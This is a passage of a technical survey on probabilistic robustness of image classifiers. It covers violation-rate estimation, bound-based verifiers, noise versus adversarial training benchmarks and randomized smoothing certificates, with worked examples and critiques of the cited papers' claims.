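A run returns a positive estimate only when at least a tenth of its current inputs are violations, so it has always found actual violations by then. Any one of them refutes a claim that the network withstands every attack inside the perturbation set, however small the estimate is.

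An estimate of zero does not support a security claim. Under uniform noise of up to 8/255, the linear classifier has a violation rate far below exp(−250), so the program would return zero and a tester would count the photograph as robust, although an attacker can flip the label with a change well inside the same limit. The estimate does strongly support a claim about noise, since no sensor will ever produce an input that flips the label by chance.

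Webb and colleagues concede that when there is "an explicit and effective adversary", the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. They add that their method may miss counterexamples whose probability is below P_min or exactly zero.

### Proving one part and sampling the rest

Mangal and colleagues make a parallel argument, starting from a different weakness of worst-case claims. A claim about the neighbours of one chosen x₀ covers no other starting input, and checking the claim for every possible starting input is computationally intractable. Their rule, which limits how far apart two outputs may be, therefore applies to pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the real-world distribution.

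Their algorithm combines proof with sampling. It places two copies of the network side by side, so that one input to the combined network is a pair of inputs to the original. It then applies abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that computes an outer approximation of everything a program can do. Working backwards from the outputs that break the rule, this step finds a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that contain every pair that breaks it, which proves that all pairs outside them are harmless. Inside the polyhedra, the algorithm estimates the probability of a violation by importance sampling, which draws many inputs from these regions and weights each by its actual probability. It adds the estimates to get the violation rate and compares this with the tolerance.

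Mangal and colleagues reported no experiments, and their plan would be hard to apply to images. The sampler discards every pair whose members are too far apart, and two photographs drawn independently are almost never close. Their rule also does not require the label to stay the same, so two nearly identical inputs with nearly tied scores can receive different labels without breaking it.

### Turning worst-case bounds into probabilities

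*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does not use sampling. Let m(x) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of some other label. Worst-case verifiers such as CROWN compute a linear function A · x + b that never exceeds m(x) in the ball of radius ε around x₀. Let μ be the value of this function at x₀. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the worst direction lowers the function's value by ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. If μ exceeds this amount, the other label cannot win anywhere in the ball.

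Random noise lowers the function much less, because its effects cancel. For independent, symmetric noise between −ε and ε on each coordinate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(m(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)),

where ‖A‖₂ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. The calculation adds almost nothing to the verifier's work, and the result is a proven bound on the probability under the assumed noise.

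For the linear classifier, where the linear function is exact, the worst-case radius is 0.009. The radius at which at least 99.99% of noise draws keep the label is 0.117, which is 13 times as large. The gains on real networks were much smaller:

| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0224 | 0.0383 | 1.7× |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 1.3× |
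| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.1311 | 3.5× |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 1.1× |
| TinyImageNet, 7-layer convolutional | 0.0725 | 0.0737 | 1.0× |

The linear function is probably the limiting factor. It has to stay below m(x) throughout the ball, so it becomes looser as the ball grows, until μ reaches zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The reported radii fit this explanation. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the radius for the smallest network only from 0.0383 to 0.0401. In a preprint of the work, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported a gain of 2.1% for the four-layer MNIST network with an older verifier and 33.9% with CROWN, which computes tighter linear functions.

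The guarantee is weaker at the larger radius. Between 0.0224 and 0.0383, nobody has proved that the smallest network has no violations. The proof shows only that at most one random perturbation in 10,000 makes the other label win. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second with fresh noise in each, that would allow a failure about every five and a half minutes. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can use the larger radius. Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence level, which is misleading because it is a probability under the noise.

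The description of the experiments gives the noise the same range as the worst-case radius, but noise that small could never change the label. The results make sense only if the range grows with the radius, as it does in the theorem. For Gaussian noise, Weng and colleagues choose σ so that each coordinate stays within ε with probability 99.7%. With the 784 independent pixels of an MNIST image, all of them stay within ε only about 12% of the time. Most noisy images therefore lie outside the region where the linear function is valid, so the Gaussian figures are approximations.

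### Proven bounds on the rate

Newer programs prove lower and upper bounds on the violation rate, then tighten them. The program in Boetius, Leue and Sutter's *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) splits the input space into boxes and computes bounds on the network's output for each box. If these bounds prove that the whole box is safe or that all of it is in violation, the program counts the box's probability as safe or violating. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again.

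Suppose that inputs are uniform on the unit square and that the network fails wherever x₁ ≥ 0.7, so the true violation rate is 0.3. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0.5 and proving the left half safe shows that the rate is at most 0.5. Splitting the right half at 0.75 and proving that the network always fails on the outer part shows that the rate is at least 0.25, which refutes a claim that it is at most one fifth. Two more splits, at 0.625 and 0.6875, lower the upper bound to 0.3125, which proves a claim that the rate is at most one third. These bounds involve no sampling, so they need no confidence level.

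On a robustness test for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. The same method can check fairness, such as whether a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones. Boetius and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem for which finding even one may be hard. Proving a rate is therefore not an easy substitute for worst-case verification, although they point out that this theoretical result does not determine which cases can be solved in practice.

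Splitting the inputs suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on the network's internal neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, t), which is a linear function once the sign of t is fixed. The program divides the problem into the cases t ≥ 0 and t < 0, computes linear bounds in each case as PROVEN does, and adds the resulting probabilities. It keeps splitting where the gap between the bounds is widest. Wang and Tsiotras prove that for ReLU networks this eventually confirms every true claim, whereas PROVEN can fail to confirm one. They report better results than earlier programs on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

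The proof is simplest for Gaussian noise, where the probability of each case is easy to compute. For other distributions, Wang and Tsiotras allow either numerical integration or random sampling. Sampling reintroduces the statistical error that the method was meant to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use sampling more safely. Samples near the safety boundary help their program decide how to divide the input space, and the program then computes a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour.

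A proven lower bound above zero on the violation rate refutes a security claim, as does a violation found by sampling, but a small proven upper bound does not support one.

### When a statistical guarantee understates the failures

In August 2025, Mu and Lim warned that existing probabilistic methods lack precision, and that the true share of adversarial examples around an input may exceed the share these methods claim to guarantee. They criticised a training method by Alexander Robey and colleagues, which estimates an image's violation rate from 100 random draws, and PRoA, a verifier that uses the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximate confidence interval. They did not criticise multi-level splitting.

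The objection to 100 draws is sound. If a network fails on 1% of perturbations, 100 random draws will include no failures 37% of the time, giving an estimated failure rate of zero. By the rule of three, 100 draws without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of only about 3% on the true rate.

Mu and Lim's example against the approximate interval doesn't work. A tester sees 2 failures in 30 draws and wants to know whether the rate is at most 1%. The approximate interval has a lower end of 1.53%, which Mu and Lim take as grounds to accept that the rate is at most 1%. But a lower end above 1% is evidence that the rate is higher than 1%. An exact test gives the same result, since a network with a rate of 1% would fail at least twice in 30 draws only 3.6% of the time. Their advice to use an exact binomial test is still good, because it takes no extra work.

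They also propose to drop the tolerance and report *tower robustness*, the probability that a network correctly labels a random neighbour of a random input. This avoids justifying a tolerance, but it averages over images, so a network scores 90% whether it fails on a tenth of the perturbations of every image or on every perturbation of a tenth of the images.

The warning applies with more force to methods that extrapolate. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) want a failure rate that engineers can use the way they use those of jet engines, and they cite the aviation guideline that an extremely improbable failure should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They explicitly assume random perturbations and no malicious adversary. Their program draws a few hundred perturbed inputs, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label for each input, fits a normal distribution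 to these values and uses it to estimate the probability of exceeding a threshold such as 60%.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the values passed a test of normality for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. For the rest, the program applies a transformation that often makes the values look normal, and it reports failure if they still do not. Levy and Katz hold that the test guarantees a sound result, but it can do so only in the range that the sample covers. Under a normal distribution, a value with a 10⁻⁹ chance of being exceeded lies about six standard deviations above the mean, and a few hundred draws seldom go beyond three. Multi-level splitting is slower, but it runs the network on inputs that produce such extreme values instead of assuming how the network behaves on them.

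## Image classifiers trained for noise or for attack

Estimating a violation rate does not change the network, but training can lower the rate or make attacks harder. A training method that does one well may have no effect on the other.

### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on a training image. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

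Write L(δ) for the loss on an image after adding a perturbation δ. Ordinary training minimises L(0), averaged over the training images. Developers who want robustness replace L(0) with one of three quantities and again average over the images:

- the average loss under random perturbation, E[L(δ)], with δ drawn from the input model p
- the worst-case loss, max L(δ), over every δ in the perturbation set
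- the loss at tolerance ρ, which is the smallest number u for which P(L(δ) > u) ≤ ρ

Developers can minimise the average loss by training on noisy copies of the images. Minimising the worst-case loss is called adversarial training. Nobody can compute that loss exactly for a deep network, so developers run an attack such as PGD on each image and train on the result.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed the objective with a tolerance in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, where they call u the ρ-essential supremum. It bounds the loss on all but a fraction ρ of perturbations and does not depend on how large the loss is on that fraction. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the objective counts the training images whose violation rate exceeds ρ. Even at ρ = 0, it is unaffected by failures of probability zero, such as those on the line where the unit-square network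 fails.

Suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations, of which 90 give a loss of 0.1, nine give a loss of 1, and one gives a loss of 8. The average loss is 0.26 and the worst-case loss is 8. With ρ = 0.05, the ρ-essential supremum is 1, because only one perturbation in 100 has a higher loss.

Robey and colleagues state that ρ = ½ recovers the average loss when the noise is symmetric. That is wrong in general, because symmetric noise does not make the losses symmetric. In this example, ρ = ½ gives 0.1, but the average loss is 0.26.

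The ρ-essential supremum is hard to minimise for a neural network, so Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which they take from portfolio management. It is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, and it has a convenient formula:

CVaR = min over α of { α + E[max(0, L(δ) − α)] / ρ }.

In the example, the worst 5% are the perturbation with loss 8 and four of those with loss 1, so CVaR is 12/5 = 2.4. For each image, the training program draws a set of random perturbations, finds α by gradient steps, and then updates the network using only the losses above α. The search for α is a convex problem for any network, so every local optimum is global, whereas PGD can stop at a perturbation far from the worst.

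Replacing the ρ-essential supremum with CVaR makes the method depend most on the perturbations that the original objective ignores. If the loss of 8 rose to 80, the ρ-essential supremum would stay at 1 and CVaR would rise from 2.4 to 16.8. The CVaR estimate is also rough, because the set-up uses 20 draws per image, and on average only one of them comes from the worst 5%.

In 2021, Leslie Rice and colleagues proposed a different compromise, which minimises (E[L(δ)^q])^(1/q). This quantity equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the worst loss as q grows. In the example, it is 0.86 at q = 2 and 5.0 at q = 10. Robey and colleagues object that it takes a lot of computation during training and that q has no plain meaning, whereas an engineer can choose ρ as a share of perturbations.

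### Is worst-case training too conservative?

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training has serious drawbacks because it guards against a few rare perturbations. It lowers accuracy on clean images, and for some problems it needs far more training examples. They support each claim with a theorem.

The theorem on accuracy concerns two classes of inputs with d coordinates. Each class is normally distributed with variance 1 in every coordinate, and the centres are at μ and −μ. Perturbations are uniform in an ℓ2 ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ. An input counts as an error if its violation rate exceeds ρ. The gap between the best linear classifier's error rate under this definition and the best ordinary error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but doesn't shrink for ρ = 0.

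With equally common classes, μ of length 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072, the best possible error rates are:

| The classifier must be correct on | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|
| the clean input | 2.3% |
| 99% of perturbations | 2.5% |
| all but one perturbation in a million | 2.8% |
| every perturbation | 15.9% |

The cause is the same √d effect as in the linear classifier. An attacker can move an input a full unit towards the other class, while random noise typically moves it by about 1/√3072, or 0.018.

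This argument against adversarial training is weaker than it first seems. The classifier that splits the space halfway between the two centres is best for all four requirements, so training for worst-case robustness would lose no clean accuracy. The 15.9% measures how demanding the worst-case requirement is. Training for worst-case robustness lowers clean accuracy only when one class is more common than the other. If the ratio is nine to one, the classifier that is best under attack misclassifies 1.9% of clean inputs, compared with 1.2% for the classifier that is best on clean inputs.

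The 2.3% in the table is the Bayes error, the rate at which even the best possible classifier fails because the classes overlap. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun concluded that this overlap puts a ceiling on the probabilistically robust accuracy that any training method can reach. The ceiling is higher than the one for worst-case robustness, and it rises with the tolerance. The example follows the same pattern, with ceilings of 97.5% at a tolerance of 1% and 84.1% for the worst case. How much the tolerance helps depends on the number of input dimensions. In one dimension, with the same μ and ε, a tolerance of 1% lowers the best error rate only from 15.9% to 15.4%, because a uniform draw from an interval often lands near one of its ends.

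The other theorem concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to get close to the best available classifier. Robey and colleagues show that for any small number ρ₀, there is a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while learning with a tolerance of ρ₀ or more needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. For ρ₀ of one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. The family is chosen to suit ρ₀, so the theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that image classification is one of them. Other researchers had already found problems that no number of examples makes learnable in the worst-case sense.

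### The CIFAR-10 result of 2022

Robey and colleagues tested their method under uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Their main score was the share of test images that a network classified correctly under at least 99% of perturbations. On CIFAR-10 their network scored 88.55%, and the best of nine other methods scored 82.90%. The lead was 5.65 percentage points, though they describe it as six and in one place as more than six. It was 1.8 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.2 points on MNIST.

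Their network had 93.82% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, close to the 94.38% of ordinary training and far above the 84.38% of adversarial training with PGD. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 0.71%, compared with 1.25% for the ordinary network and 47.07% for the adversarially trained one.

Robey and colleagues present their method as a bridge between the average case and the worst case, and they find that a smaller ρ gives more accuracy under attack and less on clean images. But the network with the headline score is suited only to random perturbations, so anyone who chose it for a system that faces attackers would give up the robustness that system needs.

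### What PRBench measured

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on equal terms, using 229 networks with ten architectures trained on seven image data sets, from MNIST to a 50-category subset of ImageNet. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. All the robust methods trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 (about 0.03). AutoAttack is a standard suite of several attacks. The noise column gives the average share of uniform perturbations of size 8/255 under which the label stays correct.

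| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct under noise | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 61 |
| AT-PR (hybrid) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 30 |

The ordinary network classifies images correctly under more than 97% of random perturbations, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.0%. Better networks also fail under attack. With ordinary training, ViT-L, a pre-trained transformer with 307 million parameters, reached 98.46% accuracy on clean images and 99.3% under noise, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. High accuracy under noise therefore does not show that a network can withstand attacks.

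Training against attacks also reduces failures in noise. Among the images that each network labels correctly, PGD training cut the violation rate from 2.36% to 0.37%. The benefit extends to images on which an attack still succeeds. For about 37.5% of test images, the PGD-trained network labels the clean image correctly but AutoAttack finds an error. Even if every noise failure occurred on those images, the network would fail on only 0.8% of their random draws on average.

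Training on random noise at least halves the violation rate under noise but leaves the network defenceless against attack. A linear classifier with equal weights needs a margin of about 1.3ε to keep its label on 99% of uniform perturbations of size ε. To keep it on all of them, it needs ε√d, or about 55ε, which is some 40 times as much. Once the margin reaches a few times ε, far less than resisting attacks requires, noise training has hardly any errors left to learn from.

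The measured robustness of a CVaR-trained network also depends heavily on the attack. The network classified 41.79% of images correctly under PGD with ten steps and 33.45% with 20 steps, but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different function. Its results differ from those of the 2022 network, which had almost four points more clean accuracy and failed against PGD too. Zhang and colleagues may have used a smaller ρ, which shifts the results in this direction. In their timings, CVaR training took twice as long as PGD training, which counts against the claim by Robey and colleagues that it needs considerably less computation than adversarial training.

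### Which images count

The percentages in the table have different denominators. Accuracy under attack is a share of all test images, while the noise score covers only the images that the network labels correctly without noise, so errors on clean images don't lower it.

Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images and perturbations on which the network is right. (The product leaves out the rare cases where noise corrects a wrong label.) For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this reverses the ranking at the radius used in training:

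| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At radius 0.03, PGD training is the worst of the five, about nine points behind ordinary training. The PGD-trained network overtakes the one trained on uniform noise between 0.08 and 0.10, when the noise is about three times as strong as anything in training. The network trained on Gaussian noise stays ahead of the PGD-trained one up to 0.10 and is level with it at 0.12. Robey and colleagues likewise report lower average accuracy on noisy images for PGD training (84.15%) than for ordinary training (91.31%), with misclassified images included.

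Both denominators are valid. The score on correctly labelled images shows whether noise will change a label. The score on all images shows whether the label will be right when the camera is noisy, which is usually what matters to someone who relies on the camera.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides robustness to noise "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at noise. This is right for a developer who must defend against attackers anyway, since the noise benefit takes no extra work. For a developer who faces only noise, PGD training on this network lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and takes ten times as long, while noise training lowers it by 0.7 points and takes no extra time. Which training method is better therefore depends on the threat model. Zhang and colleagues also publish a composite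 score, but it does not describe any particular threat because it gives equal weight to accuracy under attack, two noise scores, clean accuracy, training time and two further measures.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise how Robey and colleagues counted. The 2022 code includes images that the network misclassifies from the start, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a network should get no credit for being "robustly wrong" about an image. They are right, but the published definition already gives no such credit. Robey and colleagues compare the output with the true label, so an image that the network consistently mislabels counts as a failure. As expected, no network's score in their results exceeds its clean accuracy. Leaving these images out raises the scores of the networks that make the most errors on clean images, which are mostly the adversarially trained ones. Much of the disagreement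 between the two papers about which training is better for noise therefore comes from whether these images are counted.

Zhang and colleagues use more than one denominator. They report how much lower each noise score is on test images than on training images, and for PGD training the difference is 11.4 points. A network that scores 99.63% on test images could score at most 0.37 points higher on training images, so the 11.4 must count misclassified images as failures. The difference for the network trained on uniform noise was 4.8 points. They explain the contrast with an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance. For worst-case training, the bound has an extra term that grows with the perturbation radius and disappears when the objective averages over random perturbations. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the gap itself is larger, but the measured gap was larger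 for PGD training.

### Training on the widest region of failures

AT-PR, a 2025 method by some of the same researchers, adapts adversarial training to noise. An attack looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, which may be an isolated spot that noise would almost never hit. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points, five in the benchmark, and explores the decision boundary around each result. It then trains on the perturbation surrounded by the largest region in which every input is a violation. Shrinking that region should reduce the total probability of failure more than removing an isolated spot would.

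In the benchmark, AT-PR scored 2.5 points higher than PGD training on clean accuracy and 2.3 points lower under AutoAttack, with almost the same noise score. It took more than five times as long to train. A simpler variant, KL-PGD, did better on most measures. Zhang and colleagues generate perturbations that make the network's output differ as much as possible from its output on the clean image, then train on them with ordinary cross-entropy. The KL-PGD network reached 87.55% clean accuracy, 44.77% under AutoAttack and 99.63% under noise, at 27 seconds per epoch. So the search for wide regions does not seem to cause the gain in accuracy.

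Later experiments weaken the case for AT-PR. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*'s comparison of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, AT-PR had lower clean accuracy than PGD training (80.33% against 82.00%) and lower accuracy under a PGD attack (40.58% against 45.80%). It did better under noise only at the largest scales. The training settings differ from those of the earlier comparison, so the absolute numbers are not comparable, but AT-PR's advantage is fragile because it reverses between the two.

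### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

The main proposal of that paper, from September 2026, is another mixture of noise and attack. It generates one perturbed copy of each training image by Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with small random ones. The gradient steps lower a quantity that grows with the squared distance from the clean image and falls as the loss rises. Each copy is therefore a random draw from a distribution that favours inputs that are close to the clean image and have a high loss. The method then weights each copy in a batch by exp(−β × loss), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1, which makes the most extreme examples count for less than in standard adversarial training.

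The paper supports the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, stated in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Substituting the definitions shows that most of the terms cancel, which leaves

violation rate ≤ (average loss under noise) / (lowest loss of any violation).

Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity, such as the cross-entropy loss, can be many times its average. At a violation, some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. The right label then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.0069 under noise therefore guarantees a violation rate of at most 1%.

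The bound is correct, but it supports a simpler method, plain noise training, which improves the bound directly by lowering the average loss under noise. The paper proves that, for one image with many sampled copies and full-strength weights, its training step converges to the noise-training step. With a single copy per image, full-strength weights would give hard images almost no weight, so the paper recommends a small β, such as 0.001. An image with a loss of 10 then gets a weight only 1% below that of an image with no loss. This makes the method very nearly the same as unweighted adversarial training on the sampled copies, which is what it becomes at β = 0.

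The measured effect is a trade between the two threats. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the noise scores again cover only correctly labelled images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Noise score, scale 0.1 | Noise score, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| New method without weights | 82.96% | 32.15% | 94.86% | 79.81% |
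| New method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

The new method gains 0.3 points over PGD training under moderate noise and 3.6 points under heavy noise, but loses 13 points under attack. The paper calls the loss under attack "a nominal decrease", an understatement given that it amounts to more than a quarter of the images that PGD training had defended. On CIFAR-100 with a wider network, the gain under heavy noise was larger, with accuracy rising from 58.99% to 67.12%, while accuracy under attack fell from 24.04% to 17.26%.

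On the ResNet-18, most of the gain at scale 0.2 appears without the weights, although the paper credits them for much of the benefit. On the wider CIFAR-100 network, the weights appear to add three points, which is surprising if they differ by only about 1% within a batch. Several training runs with different random seeds would show whether the three-point gain is more than chance.

The other methods in the comparison are ordinary training and seven forms of adversarial training. The comparison does not include a network trained on random noise or with CVaR. Since the bound supports noise training, that is the comparison most needed to judge the method against random nature. An attacker would find this network easier to break than one trained with PGD.

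## Randomized smoothing, a worst-case guarantee computed from random noise

A network trained on noisy images can keep its label under 99% of random perturbations and still fail against every attack, as the CIFAR-10 results showed. Noise tests can still support a guarantee against an adversary if the developer uses randomized smoothing, which replaces the network with a majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of the input. The first guarantees for this method were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support.

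### The vote and its radius

Take any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c),

where ε adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Let A be the winning label, p_A its share of the vote and p_B the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

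R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If only two labels receive votes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. An attacker who moves the input by less than 0.58 cannot change the label that g returns, however much they know about f.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, including its size and architecture. It also needs no assumption about nature, because the developer generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly. In an ordinary noise test, the input model is a guess about what sensors or weather will do.

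### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof compares the vote at x with the vote at a shifted input x + δ. The base classifier labels every point as before, but the noise now gives some regions more probability and others less. At a point z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

exp(δ · (z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ.

If we know only p_A about f, the worst case is an f that gives label A to the points whose probability shrinks by the largest factor in the shift, and label B to the rest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, implies that no other f with the same p_A loses more votes for A. The ratio of shifted to original probability density rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the points labeled A form a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ.

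The rest is a one-dimensional calculation. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x, and the shift moves the centre of the noise ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. The share of A therefore falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 99% to 87% at worst, and a shift of 0.58 lowers it to 50% at worst. By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

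Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because f might be that half-space. For example, the linear classifier with a margin of 0.5 has a violation rate of Φ(−5) at σ = 0.1, so p_A = Φ(5) and R = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is exactly the margin. Cohen and colleagues also show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves its labels unchanged, so here the certificate holds for the original classifier too.

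### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound on p_A. It needs fresh copies because the sample that picked the winner tends to overstate the winner's share. The program treats all remaining votes as votes for the runner-up. If the bound on p_A is one half or less, the program abstains.

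Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.989, and the certified radius is 0.57. If all 100,000 vote for A, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and the radius is 0.25 × 3.81 = 0.95. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this σ, even for a classifier that returns A everywhere. Certifying twice that radius would take more than 500 trillion unanimous votes. The linear classifier is also affected by this limit, since 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.38 when the true radius is 0.5.

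Multi-level splitting estimates small failure rates with far fewer runs. Cohen and colleagues did not use it to get around this limit because it appeared to lack the formal high-probability guarantees that a certificate needs.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers g, but f may return a different class anywhere inside the radius. Suppose f returns A everywhere except in a ball of radius 0.01 around x₀, where it returns B. With 3,072 input dimensions and σ = 0.25, noisy copies of x₀ lie about 13.9 away from it and practically never land in the ball. The vote for A is therefore unanimous, and the program certifies a radius of 0.95 even though f mislabels x₀.

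A low violation rate for the original network f therefore doesn't establish a worst-case guarantee for f. Ford and colleagues estimate the distance to the nearest error as −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which equals R when μ = 1 − p_A. This is a proven minimum distance for the smoothed classifier g, but for f it is only a prediction that depends on a flat decision boundary. A developer who certifies g and then deploys f alone to save time has no guarantee against an attacker.

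The 99.9% confidence means that an unlucky set of noisy copies makes the program report too large a radius in at most one run in a thousand. In all other runs, the guarantee holds for every δ shorter than R, including the one an attacker would pick after studying f. The system must draw its noise after the input arrives, since an attacker who could predict the draws could choose an input that exploits them.

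In use, the prediction program of Cohen and colleagues can return a label from a vote among 100 copies instead of 100,000, abstaining if the result is too close. An attacker can exploit this to make the system refuse to answer. In the example with p_A = 0.99, a shift of 0.55 is inside the certified radius but may reduce the share of A to 55%, and 100 votes are too few to separate 55% from 45% at 99.9% confidence. The attacker cannot obtain a wrong label this way, except with the small probability that the sampled votes are unrepresentative.

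A certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### The price of the vote

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy samples on a 2019 graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the standard validation set would take about 64 days, and they certified 500. Prediction with 100 noisy copies of an image took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

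Smoothing also costs accuracy, because f has to recognise images in heavy noise. At σ = 0.25 the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 97, which is nearly 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. An ordinary network has never had such images in its training data, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy copies. More noise increases the radius for a given vote but makes the vote less clear. Their ImageNet results show the trade:

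| Radius (ℓ2) | Accuracy of g on clean images | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 is small for an image with 150,528 values. It could alter 1,000 of them by eight brightness levels each.

### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink

The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius r lie r√d from its centre, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers the whole ℓ∞ ball only if r is at most R/√d. With σ = 0.25 and a unanimous vote of 100,000 noise samples, R is 0.95. This certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 4.4/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.6/255 on a 224 × 224 image, which is less than one brightness level.

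Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give natural guarantees for other norms. Later theorems rule out a real improvement for the ℓ∞ norm. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. For uniform noise, the radius shrinks like 1/d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extended the negative result to any noise distribution that protects every base classifier. They showed that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise on 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to d.

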